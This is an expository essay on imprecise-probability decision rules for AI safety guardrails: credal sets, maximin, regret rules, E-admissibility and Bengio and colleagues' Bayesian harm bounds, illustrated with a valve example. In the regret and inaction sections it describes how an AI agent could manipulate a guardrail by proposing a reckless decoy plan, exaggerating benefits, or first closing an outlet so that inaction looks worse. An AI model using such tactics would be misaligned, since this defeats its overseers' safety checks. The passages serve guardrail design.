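Defenders of imprecision, including Joyce, answer that the interval is only a summary of the set. Each member obeys the reflection principle, because the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. The set also changes differently after the two outcomes. A member with x = 0.9 moves to 0.9 if "X" faces up and to 0.1 if "not X" does, but the interval is 0 to 1 in both cases. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum (2015) add that the player learns that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, and that learning "if and only if"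 statements produces surprising results even with sharp credences.

These replies show that credal sets are not inconsistent, but they don't help a guardrail, which uses only the upper end of the interval. Suppose a tank leaks on 1 per cent of days, and pumping on such a day causes harm. A lamp detects leaks perfectly, but nobody recorded whether a lit lamp means a leak or no leak. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the upper probability of harm from pumping is 0.01. Once someone has looked, it is 1, whether the lamp is lit or dark, because one member of the set then assigns probability 1 to a leak. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would therefore allow pumping until someone looked at the lamp, then forbid it.

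Each figure is valid for a different claim. On a given day, the lamp's state means either that there is a leak or that there is none, so only a bound of 1 is certain to hold for that day. An operator who always pumps and ignores the lamp will cause harm on 1 per cent of days, and every member of the set gives this rate. A Bayesian who thinks the two wirings equally likely stays at 0.01 after looking for the first time, which is right as a long-run rate but gives little information about that day. Because leaks are rare, a month of lit lamps would convince anyone that lit means no leak. The set's bound nevertheless stays at 1, through belief inertia, as long as one member is certain that lit means a leak, so here too the designer needs a ceiling below 1 on the probability that any member gives to that wiring.

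In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never makes a decision worse on average for an agent with sharp credences who maximises expected value. Because of dilation, this can fail with credal sets, as the lamp shows. Designers who add sensors to a system with a credal world model cannot assume that each one will tighten the harm bound.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument for sharp credences is about choices. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers an agent bet A and, immediately after she accepts or refuses it, bet B. She knows about both offers in advance, cares only about money, and will not change her mind about H between the offers.

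| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain if H has probability 0.10 | Expected gain if H has probability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

An agent who refuses both bets gives up a certain $5, and Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would do so. An agent with sharp credences never refuses both. If p is the agent's probability for H, the expected gain from A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the expected gain from B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

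Now suppose the agent's credence in H is the interval from 0.10 to 0.80. Some members of her credal set favour A and some oppose it, and the same is true of B. This seems to permit her to accept or refuse each bet, and therefore to refuse both.

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if her credence were the midpoint, 0.45. A ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her, even though her evidence is too vague to determine an exact credence. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her interval to between 0.60 and 0.80, so that she accepts B. But then putting on a raincoat would have to make people more confident of rain. Third, consistency could require someone who has refused A to accept B. Elga compares an agent who has refused A with one who was only ever offered B. Both care only about money, and the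 remaining choice has the same consequences for both, so he sees no reason why rationality should require different things of them.

*Unsharp sharpness* (Sahlin and Weirich) defends choosing the option whose worst expected gain over the set of probabilities is highest. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule survives his argument if the agent thinks ahead. If she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst expected gain of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose worst expected gain is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, she accepts A. But Elga notes that the rule can require an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

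*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that an agent may reasonably refuse both bets. It also points out that his reasoning would show that any two goods can be compared, which few people believe. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise and can only ask readers to imagine an agent who refuses both bets, which is thin support for a conclusion about all rational belief.

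The argument has even less force against a guardrail with a low threshold. If a guardrail allows actions only when the probability of harm is below 0.10, allowing one amounts to accepting a bet that wins $1 if there is no harm and loses $9 if there is. Two such bets on opposite sides of the same claim always lose $8 in total, so the guardrail is right to refuse both. Elga's pair guarantees a gain only because each bet can win more than it can lose, which corresponds to a threshold above 0.5.

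Harms do not always add up like money. For example, opening an inlet or an outlet alone can be dangerous, while opening both is safe. A guardrail with imprecise probabilities that judges the two actions one at a time may reject both, but so would one with a sharp probability of 0.5 for each harm. Assessing whole plans solves this problem equally well for either representation.

Elga's conclusion is also more compatible with credal sets than his title suggests. He allows that the same evidence may permit several credence functions, provided that each is sharp. Suppose two engineers have equally defensible priors for the pressure gauge. One gives the stuck-gauge theory a weight of 1/3 and the other 0.80, and each divides the rest equally. After the readings, their probabilities of harm are 0.0169 and 0.089. A bound that both can accept must be at least 0.089, which is the upper probability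 over the set of their two priors, even though neither engineer has an imprecise belief. Elga also allows that theories of choice with sets of probabilities may be sound advice for agents who are not perfectly rational, which would include a guardrail's designers.

### Scoring a forecast that is an interval

The remaining objection concerns how to reward accuracy. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. Under the Brier score, a forecast of q for an event costs (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is p expects a penalty of

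p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p and nowhere else. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that an honest report is the only best report. For imprecise forecasts even the basic ideas are less settled. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what it means to say that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 20 and 30 per cent.

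In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly by showing that five assumptions cannot all hold if forecasts can be intervals. The first three are that the penalty for a forecast is a number, that it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and that it changes gradually as the forecast changes. The fourth is that anyone who considers a forecast rational must also consider rational any other forecast whose penalty is no higher whatever the outcome. The fifth is that each rational forecaster regards only their own forecast as rational.

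To see why for a single event, suppose two different intervals have the same penalty if the event happens. One of them must do at least as well as the other if the event doesn't happen, so a forecaster who holds the other interval would have to regard both as rational. The last assumption forbids this, so every interval needs its own penalty if the event happens.

An interval has two ends, so a forecaster can move through a loop of different intervals by shifting one end at a time, for example from [0.2, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.6], [0.3, 0.7], [0.2, 0.7] and back to [0.2, 0.6]. Because the penalty changes gradually along this loop and ends at its starting value, two different intervals must have the same penalty. Sharp forecasts avoid this problem because a forecaster who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back must pass through the same numbers again.

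Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. Joyce denies that one number can measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise credence. Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb instead see the theorem as a reason to reject imprecision. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop the requirement that a rational forecaster regard only their own forecast as rational. Under the remaining conditions, every acceptable measure of inaccuracy gives an interval the same score as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, a forecast of exactly 0.5 and a forecast of 0 to 1 always receive the same penalty. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer an imprecise credence, and that the case for imprecision rests on the quality of the evidence.

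The theorem matters when somebody wants to train or pay a forecaster to report a credal set. It does not affect whether an upper probability is a valid bound. If modellers write down a set of distributions and a program finds the highest harm probability in that set, nobody needs a reward for honest reporting.

Even then, a harm bound needs only one number, the upper end. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of harm lies between 0.05 and 0.30, and chooses the report that minimises the worst expected Brier penalty over that interval. Reporting the midpoint, 0.175, has a worst expected penalty of about 0.226, while reporting 0.30 has a worst expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible. In general, such a forecaster reports the upper end if the whole interval lies below 0.5, and the lower end if it lies above 0.5. If the interval contains 0.5, the forecaster reports 0.5. Reports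 in the last two cases can be too low to serve as bounds, but a guardrail with a threshold below 0.5 would reject the action anyway.

This works only if the forecaster is cautious in this way. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), forecasters with imprecise beliefs cannot settle on their own how to choose, so the person who will use the forecast has to communicate his or her preferences. A neural network trained with the Brier score is not cautious in this way by default, because training minimises the average penalty on the examples it receives. To obtain an upper probability from it, developers would first have to write down a credal set themselves, then select training examples adversarially from the distributions in that set.

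## Rules for vetoing an action under a set of probabilities

A credal set gives an action a range of harm probabilities, but the range alone does not determine whether to allow the action. The guardrail in the chemical plant compares the upper end of the range with a threshold. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules, most of which also weigh an action's benefits, and these rules lead to different decisions about the valve.

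To compare them, the valve needs payoffs. Let opening it be worth 1 if no harm follows and −10 if harm does, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If the probability of harm is p, the expected payoff of opening the valve is

1 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 1 − 11p.

This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 0.091. It equals 0.989 if the gauge works (theory A), 0.45 if the gauge reads low (theory B) and −5.6 if the gauge is stuck (theory C). With the posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the average is 0.81, so a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff opens the valve.

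### Maximin expected utility

The maximin rule values each option at its lowest expected payoff over the credal set and selects the option with the highest value. Opening the valve has a value of −5.6 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so maximin vetoes the action.

The usual justification for maximin comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published as an article in 1989. They impose six conditions on a person's preferences among acts. An act assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state.

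| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive. |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse. |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
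| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent among all acts. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences meet the first five conditions exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some credal set. If the sixth condition also holds, only one such set fits the preferences.

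Certainty-independence weakens the classical independence axiom by applying only to mixtures with constant acts, rather than with any act. This allows a preference for hedging. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on black. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. A person who follows maximin is indifferent between the two bets but strictly prefers the coin toss to either, whereas the classical axiom requires indifference among all three.

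The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but not that the set contains the true distribution, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the person's preferences, not from evidence about the world. An operator who left the stuck-gauge theory out of the set could satisfy all six conditions and still open the valve when the gauge was stuck.

A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, puts a weight a on the worst expected payoff and 1 − a on the best. For the valve this gives

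−5.6a + 0.989(1 − a),

which is positive only if a is below 0.15. The evidence does not determine a, so the designer has to choose how pessimistic to be.

### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's payoff. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a rule that selects the option whose largest expected regret across the distributions in the set is smallest.

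Opening the valve has a regret of 10 if it causes harm and 0 otherwise, so its expected regret is 10p. Doing nothing has a regret of 1 if opening would have been harmless, so its expected regret is 1 − p. The largest expected regret is 6 for opening, under theory C, and 0.999 for doing nothing, under theory A, so the rule vetoes opening the valve.

Regret can also be measured separately under each theory, against the option with the best expected payoff under that theory. The maximum regret is then 5.6 for acting and 0.989 for not acting, so the verdict is the same, but the two versions can disagree in other cases. Let L and U be the lower and upper probabilities of harm, with 1/11 lying between them. Regret by state allows the action if 10U + L is below 1, while regret by theory allows it if U + L is below 2/11. These conditions match Hurwicz's rule with a = 10/11 and a = 1/2 respectively.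 If L is 0.001 and U is 0.15, regret by theory allows the action and regret by state does not.

Both versions depend on the menu, the list of options being compared. Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a delivery robot that has fallen and broken either one cupcake or ten. It can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and count the broken ones. Counting has the smallest worst-case regret, 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the others. If the menu also includes a gamble with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the worst-case regret of counting rises to 14,999 while that of continuing stays at 10,000. Adding the gamble therefore reverses the ranking of counting and continuing, even though the gamble is worse than both.

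For this reason, an AI agent could manipulate a guardrail that used regret. Suppose the agent also proposes a reckless version of its plan, which is worth 10 if harmless and −100 if harmful and causes harm in the same cases. The worst-case regret, measured by state, is now 9.6 for opening the valve as first proposed, 9.99 for doing nothing and 60 for the reckless plan. The guardrail would allow the original action, which it vetoed before the reckless plan was added. Under maximin, adding options never changes the order of the existing ones.

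### Weighting regret by evidence

Minimax regret, like maximin, ignores how badly theory C fits the logged readings. Halpern and Leung's own rule, minimax weighted expected regret, uses this information. Each theory starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and after new evidence

new weight = old weight × probability of the evidence under the theory ÷ the largest such product.

If the three theories start with a weight of 1, the readings change the weights to 1, 0.089 and 0.022. The rule multiplies each theory's expected regret by its weight before taking the maximum. The weighted regret of opening the valve is now 0.13, because theory C contributes 0.022 × 6, while that of doing nothing is still 0.999, so the rule allows the action. If regret is measured by theory, the two values are 0.12 and 0.989, and the rule still allows the action.

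The rule is ordinary minimax regret when all the weights are 1, and it maximises expected payoff when only one theory has a weight above 0. Halpern and Leung show that repeated observations from a stable source almost surely move the weights towards a single distribution, so the rule avoids belief inertia. If the source is not stable, as with a gauge that can work for a month and stick this morning, last month's readings are weak evidence about today, and it is a mistake to reduce the weight of theory C because of them.

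With equal starting weights, the weights are the posterior probabilities divided by the largest of them. But the rule takes a maximum where a Bayesian takes a sum, so it can be less cautious than the posterior average. If the loss from harm were 65 instead of 10, the average payoff of opening the valve would be −0.12, and a Bayesian would veto it. The weighted regret of opening would be 0.87, still below 0.999, so Halpern and Leung's rule would allow it.

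The number of theories affects a Bayesian average but not this rule. Suppose engineers replace the stuck-gauge theory with 100 theories about different ways the gauge could stick. Each has the same prior weight as A and B, and each has the original theory's fit to the readings and its harm probability of 0.60. The average probability of harm rises to 0.40, while the weighted regret of opening the valve stays at 0.13. The rule is therefore unaffected by arbitrary ways of dividing up a hypothesis, but it also counts many unlikely dangers as no more than one.

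Halpern and Leung compare their method with one by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who keep only the distributions whose likelihood, relative to the best one, exceeds a cutoff. This works much like a plausible set, and maximin allows the valve to open only if the cutoff removes theory C. Halpern and Leung object that the cutoff is a new and somewhat arbitrary parameter. Weighted regret doesn't need a cutoff, because a theory's influence declines gradually.

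Dalrymple cites a 2012 version of Halpern and Leung's work in his thesis for Safeguarded AI. He lists regret calculations among the operations a specification language should support, along with counterfactual queries, worst-case searches and probability bounds. Such a language could express several of these rules, and whoever writes the specification would have to choose one.

### Rules that leave options open

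The remaining rules eliminate options and may leave more than one. They do not require that an agent be able to rank every pair of options.

- Interval dominance eliminates an option if its best expected payoff is below the worst expected payoff of another option.
- Maximality eliminates an option if some other single option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all the options.

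Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how these rules differ using an agent who must pick one of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Range of expected payoff | Rules that keep the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
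| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance does not rule out bet 6, because its best expected payoff, 2.78, exceeds the guaranteed 2.35 of bet 5. Maximality does rule it out, because bet 1 is better at every probability of heads up to 0.75, which covers the whole range. The two rules differ here because interval dominance compares one bet's best case with another's worst case, while maximality compares both bets at the same probability.

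Maximin selects bet 5, but no distribution in the set makes it the best bet. Bet 3 is better if the probability of heads is above 0.35, and bet 2 is better if it is below about 0.41. Neither beats bet 5 throughout the range, so maximality keeps it. Troffaes considers this a weakness of maximality, because an agent who picks bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. An agent who can randomise would therefore never need bet 5, and maximin would no longer select it.

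Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Both reduce to maximising expected payoff when the set contains a single distribution, as *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes. Interval dominance also agrees with them in the valve example, because doing nothing has a fixed payoff of 0. Opening the valve is better than doing nothing under theories A and B and worse under theory C, so all three rules keep both options.

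| Rule | Opening the valve | Doing nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.81 | 0 | Open |
| Maximin | −5.6 | 0 | Veto |
| Hurwicz | 0.989 − 6.589a | 0 | Open if a is below 0.15 |
| Minimax regret, by state (lower is better) | 6 | 0.999 | Veto |
| Weighted regret, by state (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.999 | Open |
| Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | −5.6 to 0.989 | 0 | Undecided |

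### Defaults when the rule is undecided

A guardrail must either allow an action or veto it, so a designer who uses one of the rules that can leave the choice undecided has to add a default. When the choice is between one risky action and a safe alternative, the default determines how cautious the guardrail is. If the default is to veto, the guardrail allows the valve to open only when the upper probability of harm is below 1/11, as maximin requires. If the default is to allow, the guardrail vetoes only when the lower probability is above 1/11, so one theory that puts the probability of harm at or below 1/11 is enough to open the valve.

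Troffaes points out that these three rules leave fewer options as the credal set shrinks, whereas maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. An undecided verdict identifies cases that more evidence could settle. A maximin veto doesn't, because it looks the same whether every theory predicts harm or only one does.

Suppose a technician can find out for certain whether the gauge is stuck, which lowers the payoff by 0.1, and will open the valve only if the gauge is not stuck. The payoff of this option is 0.889 under theory A, 0.35 under theory B and −0.1 under theory C. Its posterior average is 0.826, slightly more than the 0.814 for opening the valve without a check. Both versions of minimax regret also select the check. Maximin rejects it because its worst payoff, −0.1, is below the 0 for doing nothing, so an operator who followed maximin would leave the valve shut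 indefinitely.

Dalrymple's thesis has another kind of default. When nobody can verify that the high-performance controller is safe, the system should switch to a backup policy that does the task less well but meets the safety specification in a wider variety of situations. For the valve, the backup might release gas slowly through a filter. The backup needs its own guarantee, so its designers must check it against the same theories.

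### A plain threshold on harm

The guardrail's threshold on the upper probability of harm is equivalent to maximin for one particular ratio of payoffs. If a harmless action gains g, a harmful one loses l and doing nothing is worth 0, maximin allows the action when

upper probability of harm < g ÷ (g + l).

A threshold of 0.10 is therefore right for an action that loses nine times as much if it causes harm as it gains if it doesn't. Suppose an urgent repair gains 5 if it causes no harm and loses 10 if it does, and its upper probability of harm is 0.20. Its worst expected payoff is 5 − 15 × 0.20 = 2, so maximin allows it, but the threshold of 0.10 vetoes it.

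Ignoring benefits is a disadvantage for urgent repairs but useful against an unreliable agent. A guardrail that weighs benefits has to estimate them, and an agent could get dangerous actions approved by exaggerating what they would achieve. With a plain threshold, the designers have to estimate only harm. The threshold also doesn't depend on which other actions are proposed, so adding reckless proposals can't change whether the original one is vetoed.

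A threshold does not rank the actions that pass it. For example, two actions with the same gain could both pass even if one has an upper harm probability of 0.09 and the other 0.001. A designer could use the threshold to remove dangerous actions and another rule to choose among the rest.

### When doing nothing causes harm

So far we have assumed that doing nothing is safe. But in a real plant, the pressure may keep rising while the valve stays shut. Suppose the theories also give a probability of harm for doing nothing, and that harm is a loss of 10 whether or not we act.

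| Theory | Harm if the valve opens | Harm if it stays shut | Expected payoff of opening | Expected payoff of staying shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gauge works) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.989 | −0.01 |
| B (gauge reads low) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −1 |
| C (gauge has stuck) | 0.60 | 0.70 | −5.6 | −7 |

Opening the valve is now better under every theory, so the posterior average, maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all select it. Interval dominance still doesn't settle the choice, because the two ranges of payoffs overlap. The plain threshold still vetoes opening because its upper probability of harm is 0.60, even though the upper probability of harm from doing nothing is 0.70. Applying the threshold to inaction as well would rule out both options.

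Dalrymple's counterfactual specification addresses this by counting only harm that inaction would have avoided. Under theory C, the probability of such harm can be anything from 0 to 0.30, depending on how the harm from opening the valve is related to the harm from leaving it shut. It is 0 if the valve releases gas only when the tank would have burst anyway, 0.18 if the two harms are independent, and 0.30 if they coincide as rarely as possible. With a limit of 0.10, the action passes only in the first case.

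The three theories give only separate harm probabilities for opening the valve and for keeping it shut, which do not settle the question. A world model for this specification must also describe what would have happened in the same circumstances without the AI. If nobody knows, the cautious course is to include every possible relation between the outcomes with and without the AI in the credal set, which gives an upper probability of 0.30 and a veto. Regret by state needs the same information, because it compares the payoffs of different options in one state. LawZero's guardrail does not need it, because it compares the overall probabilities of harm. Opening the valve lowers the posterior probability of harm from 0.0229 to 0.0169, so that guardrail would allow the action.

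An agent can exploit any rule that compares an action with inaction by acting in several steps. It could first close the only other outlet, which is harmless at that moment, and then propose opening the dangerous valve because inaction has become worse. Measuring inaction from the start of the agent's plan prevents this, but the guardrail must then track what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

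### Plans that a guardrail approves and later rejects

Preferences are dynamically inconsistent when a person makes the best plan available and later wants to abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, provides a two-step example. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, no harm follows. Otherwise, an agent must guess whether it is red or black, and a wrong guess leads to harm.

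Before the announcement, the plan to name black causes harm only if the ball is red, which has probability 1/3. The plan to name red causes harm if the ball is black, which has an upper probability of 2/3. Under maximin, the agent plans to name black, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 allows this plan.

Then the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If λ is the original probability of black, the updated probability of red is

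(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + λ),

which ranges from 1/3 to 1 as λ falls from 2/3 to 0. Naming black now has an upper probability of harm of 1. Naming red has an upper probability of 2/3. The guardrail rejects the step it has just approved, and an agent that follows maximin switches to red. An agent that always switches is in effect following the plan to name red, whose worst case was twice as bad at the outset.

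A Bayesian with a single value of λ never reverses in this way. Before the announcement, the probability of harm is 1/3 for the plan to name black and λ for the plan to name red. Updating divides both by 1/3 + λ, so their order stays the same. The reversal under a credal set occurs because the worst-case member of the set changes after the announcement. Before it, the plan to name black has the same probability of harm for every λ, but afterwards its worst case is λ = 0.

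Minimising worst-case regret can reverse a plan even without new information. Halpern and Leung describe a diner who is allergic either to MSG or to basil and must choose between a Chinese and an Italian restaurant. Going to the Chinese restaurant and ordering plain rice has the smallest worst-case regret, 5. Once the diner is there, Italian food is no longer an option, and the worst-case regret is 2 for a stir-fry and 3 for rice. The diner therefore orders the stir-fry, which might contain the allergen. According to Halpern and Leung, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved that essentially every rule that departs from maximising expected utility and meets some minimal conditions leads to dynamic inconsistency.

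One remedy is to commit to a plan after approving it. In the urn example, this keeps the probability of harm at 1/3. The plan must specify in advance how to respond to every alarm, because the guardrail will not evaluate the plan again. But designers rarely foresee every alarm.

Another remedy is to plan backwards from the last step. An agent that foresees switching to red treats the plan of naming black as infeasible. It evaluates the whole sequence at 2/3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the sequence before it starts. This removes the reversal but gives up the better plan. A rule based on regret must also specify whether the menu contains all plans or only the feasible ones, which Halpern and Leung leave as an open problem. A third approach, the infra-Bayesian update, avoids the reversal by retaining what would have happened in the cases that the evidence has ruled out.

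E-admissibility works better in the urn example. Both names are E-admissible before and after the announcement, so an agent may keep to its plan. Teddy Seidenfeld has argued for E-admissibility over maximin in such sequential problems, as Troffaes and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) report. This helps only if an undecided guardrail continues a plan it has already approved, in which case the agent names black. If the guardrail always vetoes when undecided, it again rejects the second step. Continuing by default would be dangerous, though, if an agent could get a vague plan approved and fill in the details later.

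## Proofs of harm bounds from a Bayesian posterior

Decision rules for credal sets take the set as given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2025 conference paper by Bengio and colleagues, instead uses the posterior to choose the set and proves how often the true theory belongs to it. The proof assumes realizability, an exact posterior and a countable list of theories (theories that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

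If observations are independent, a harm bound provably holds from some unknown time onwards. If observations may depend on earlier ones, there are bounds that provably hold at all times with a probability that the designer chooses.

### Independent observations

Suppose engineers test the gauge repeatedly under unchanged conditions, so that each reading is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each reading multiplies the ratio of two theories' posterior weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that reading. If the true theory gives reading z the probability p(z) and a rival gives it q(z), the logarithm of the ratio moves in favour of the truth by an average of

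D = Σ p(z) ln(p(z) ÷ q(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible readings. Statisticians call D the relative entropy, and it is positive whenever the two theories differ. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm grows without limit and the rival's weight shrinks to zero.

An infinite list of theories needs a stronger argument, because infinitely many rivals might together keep some weight. Bengio and colleagues use a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. It implies that the posterior converges to the true theory with probability 1, except perhaps when the true theory belongs to a set with a total prior weight of zero. A theory with a positive prior weight cannot belong to that set, so if it is true, then with probability 1 its posterior weight converges to 1 and, after some number N of observations, always exceeds that of every rival (Proposition 3.1). The argument fails for a list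 with one theory for each possible bias of a coin, because each theory can have a prior weight of zero, but other theorems give similar convergence for many such families.

Proposition 3.3 turns this convergence into a harm bound. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight w by its harm probability h, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. Let s be the selected theory and let an asterisk mark the true one. By the choice of s,

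w_s h_s ≥ w* h*.

After N observations, w* is at least as large as w_s, so w* h_s ≥ w_s h_s ≥ w* h*. Dividing by w* gives the bound h_s ≥ h*.

For the valve, the products are 0.0009 for theory A (the gauge works), 0.0040 for theory B (it reads low) and 0.0120 for theory C (it is stuck). The guardrail selects C and its harm probability of 0.60, although C has only 2 per cent of the posterior. If A is true, further readings will lower the weights of B and C. The guardrail will switch to A, and so to the true harm probability of 0.001, once B has less than 1/50 of A's weight and C has less than 1/600 of it.

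### Why N gives no guarantee at a particular time

N depends on which theory is true and on observations that nobody has made yet, so an operator cannot tell whether it has passed. Suppose the gauge is stuck, but the first readings happen to look normal and the posterior weights of A, B and C are 0.915, 0.08 and 0.005. B now has the largest product, 0.0040 against 0.0030 for C, so the guardrail uses a bound of 0.05 when the true probability of harm is 0.60. Proposition 3.3 still holds, because N has not yet passed.

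The number of observations needed to favour the true theory over a rival depends on the relative entropy D between them. For example, a coin is fair, and the fair-coin theory and a rival start with the same prior weight. If the rival gives heads a probability of 0.6, the fair-coin theory needs about 230 tosses on average to become 100 times as probable as the rival. If the rival gives heads a probability of 0.51, the fair-coin theory needs about 23,000. The most troublesome rivals for a guardrail predict almost the same observations as the truth but much less harm. Bengio and colleagues note that assumptions about the prior and the theories would give a rate of convergence, but their proposition does not need one, and they do not derive a value of N.

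Independent observations are also hard to get from an agent at work, because the agent changes its behaviour as it learns from what it observes, and this changes the distribution of later observations.

### The inverse weight of the truth

For dependent data, a theory assigns each new observation a probability given the whole history, so "the gauge works for a month and then sticks" can be a single theory. The posterior is no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth. For example, if two theories disagree only about the first observation, their weights change once and then stay the same.

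The posterior weight of the true theory, w*, is still unlikely to become very small. To prove this, Bengio and colleagues show that its inverse, 1/w*, is a supermartingale under the true theory, which means that its expected next value, given everything observed so far, is at most its present value.

Let wⱼ be the current posterior weight of theory j, and let pⱼ(z) be the probability that theory j gives to z as the next observation. If z occurs, Bayes' rule changes the weight of the truth to

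w* p*(z) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(z),

and its inverse to

Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(z) ÷ (w* p*(z)).

To find the expected inverse under the true theory, multiply this expression by p*(z) and add up the results over every z for which p*(z) is positive. The factor p*(z) cancels, which leaves

expected new inverse = (1 ÷ w*) × Σ_z Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(z) ≤ 1 ÷ w*.

The double sum is at most 1, because the weights add up to 1 and each theory's probabilities for the possible observations also add up to 1. It is less than 1 only if some rival theory gives positive probability to observations that are impossible under the true theory.

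For example, if two theories each have weight 1/2 and one of them is true, the inverse weight of the true theory is 2. The true theory gives an alarm a probability of 0.5, and the rival gives it 0.8. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's weight falls to 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38, and its inverse rises to 2.6. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71, and the inverse falls to 1.4. Both outcomes have probability 0.5 under the true theory, so the average inverse is still 2. The average weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.55.

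### From the supermartingale to a limit on bad luck

Proposition 4.2 follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality using the price of a share. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory, and let the share's price be the inverse of that theory's current weight. An investor buys the share for 1/P* and sells it as soon as the price reaches 1/(δP*), for some δ between 0 and 1, or at a deadline if the price has not reached that level.

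Because the price never rises in expectation, the investor's average proceeds cannot exceed 1/P*. Let c be the probability that the price reaches the target before the deadline. The price is never negative, so the average proceeds are at least c/(δP*). Therefore

c ÷ (δP*) ≤ 1 ÷ P*, which gives c ≤ δ.

The same limit holds for every deadline, so it also holds without one. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

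Each theory about the gauge had a prior weight of 1/3. At δ = 0.10, the true theory's weight therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.033. Theory C, that the gauge is stuck, now has a weight of 0.02, which is 0.06 × 1/3. If the gauge really is stuck, the chance that C's weight would ever fall this low is at most 6 per cent. By contrast, the posterior probability that the gauge is stuck is 2 per cent.

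No general proof can improve on this limit by much. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in the first observation, which can be 0 or 1. The true theory gives 1 a probability of δ, and the rival gives it a probability of 1. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.10, then with probability 0.10 the first observation is 1, which permanently lowers the true theory's weight to 0.001/0.991, or about 0.00101. This is just above the proven floor of 0.001.

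### Two bounds for dependent data

The simpler harm bound, Proposition 4.3, divides the largest product of weight and harm probability by δP*:

h* ≤ max over all theories of (w × h) ÷ (δP*).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When the true theory's weight w* is at least δP*, the ratio w*/(δP*) is at least 1, so the true theory's harm probability h* is at most w*h*/(δP*). The maximum of wh/(δP*) over all theories is at least as large as this value, so it also bounds h*.

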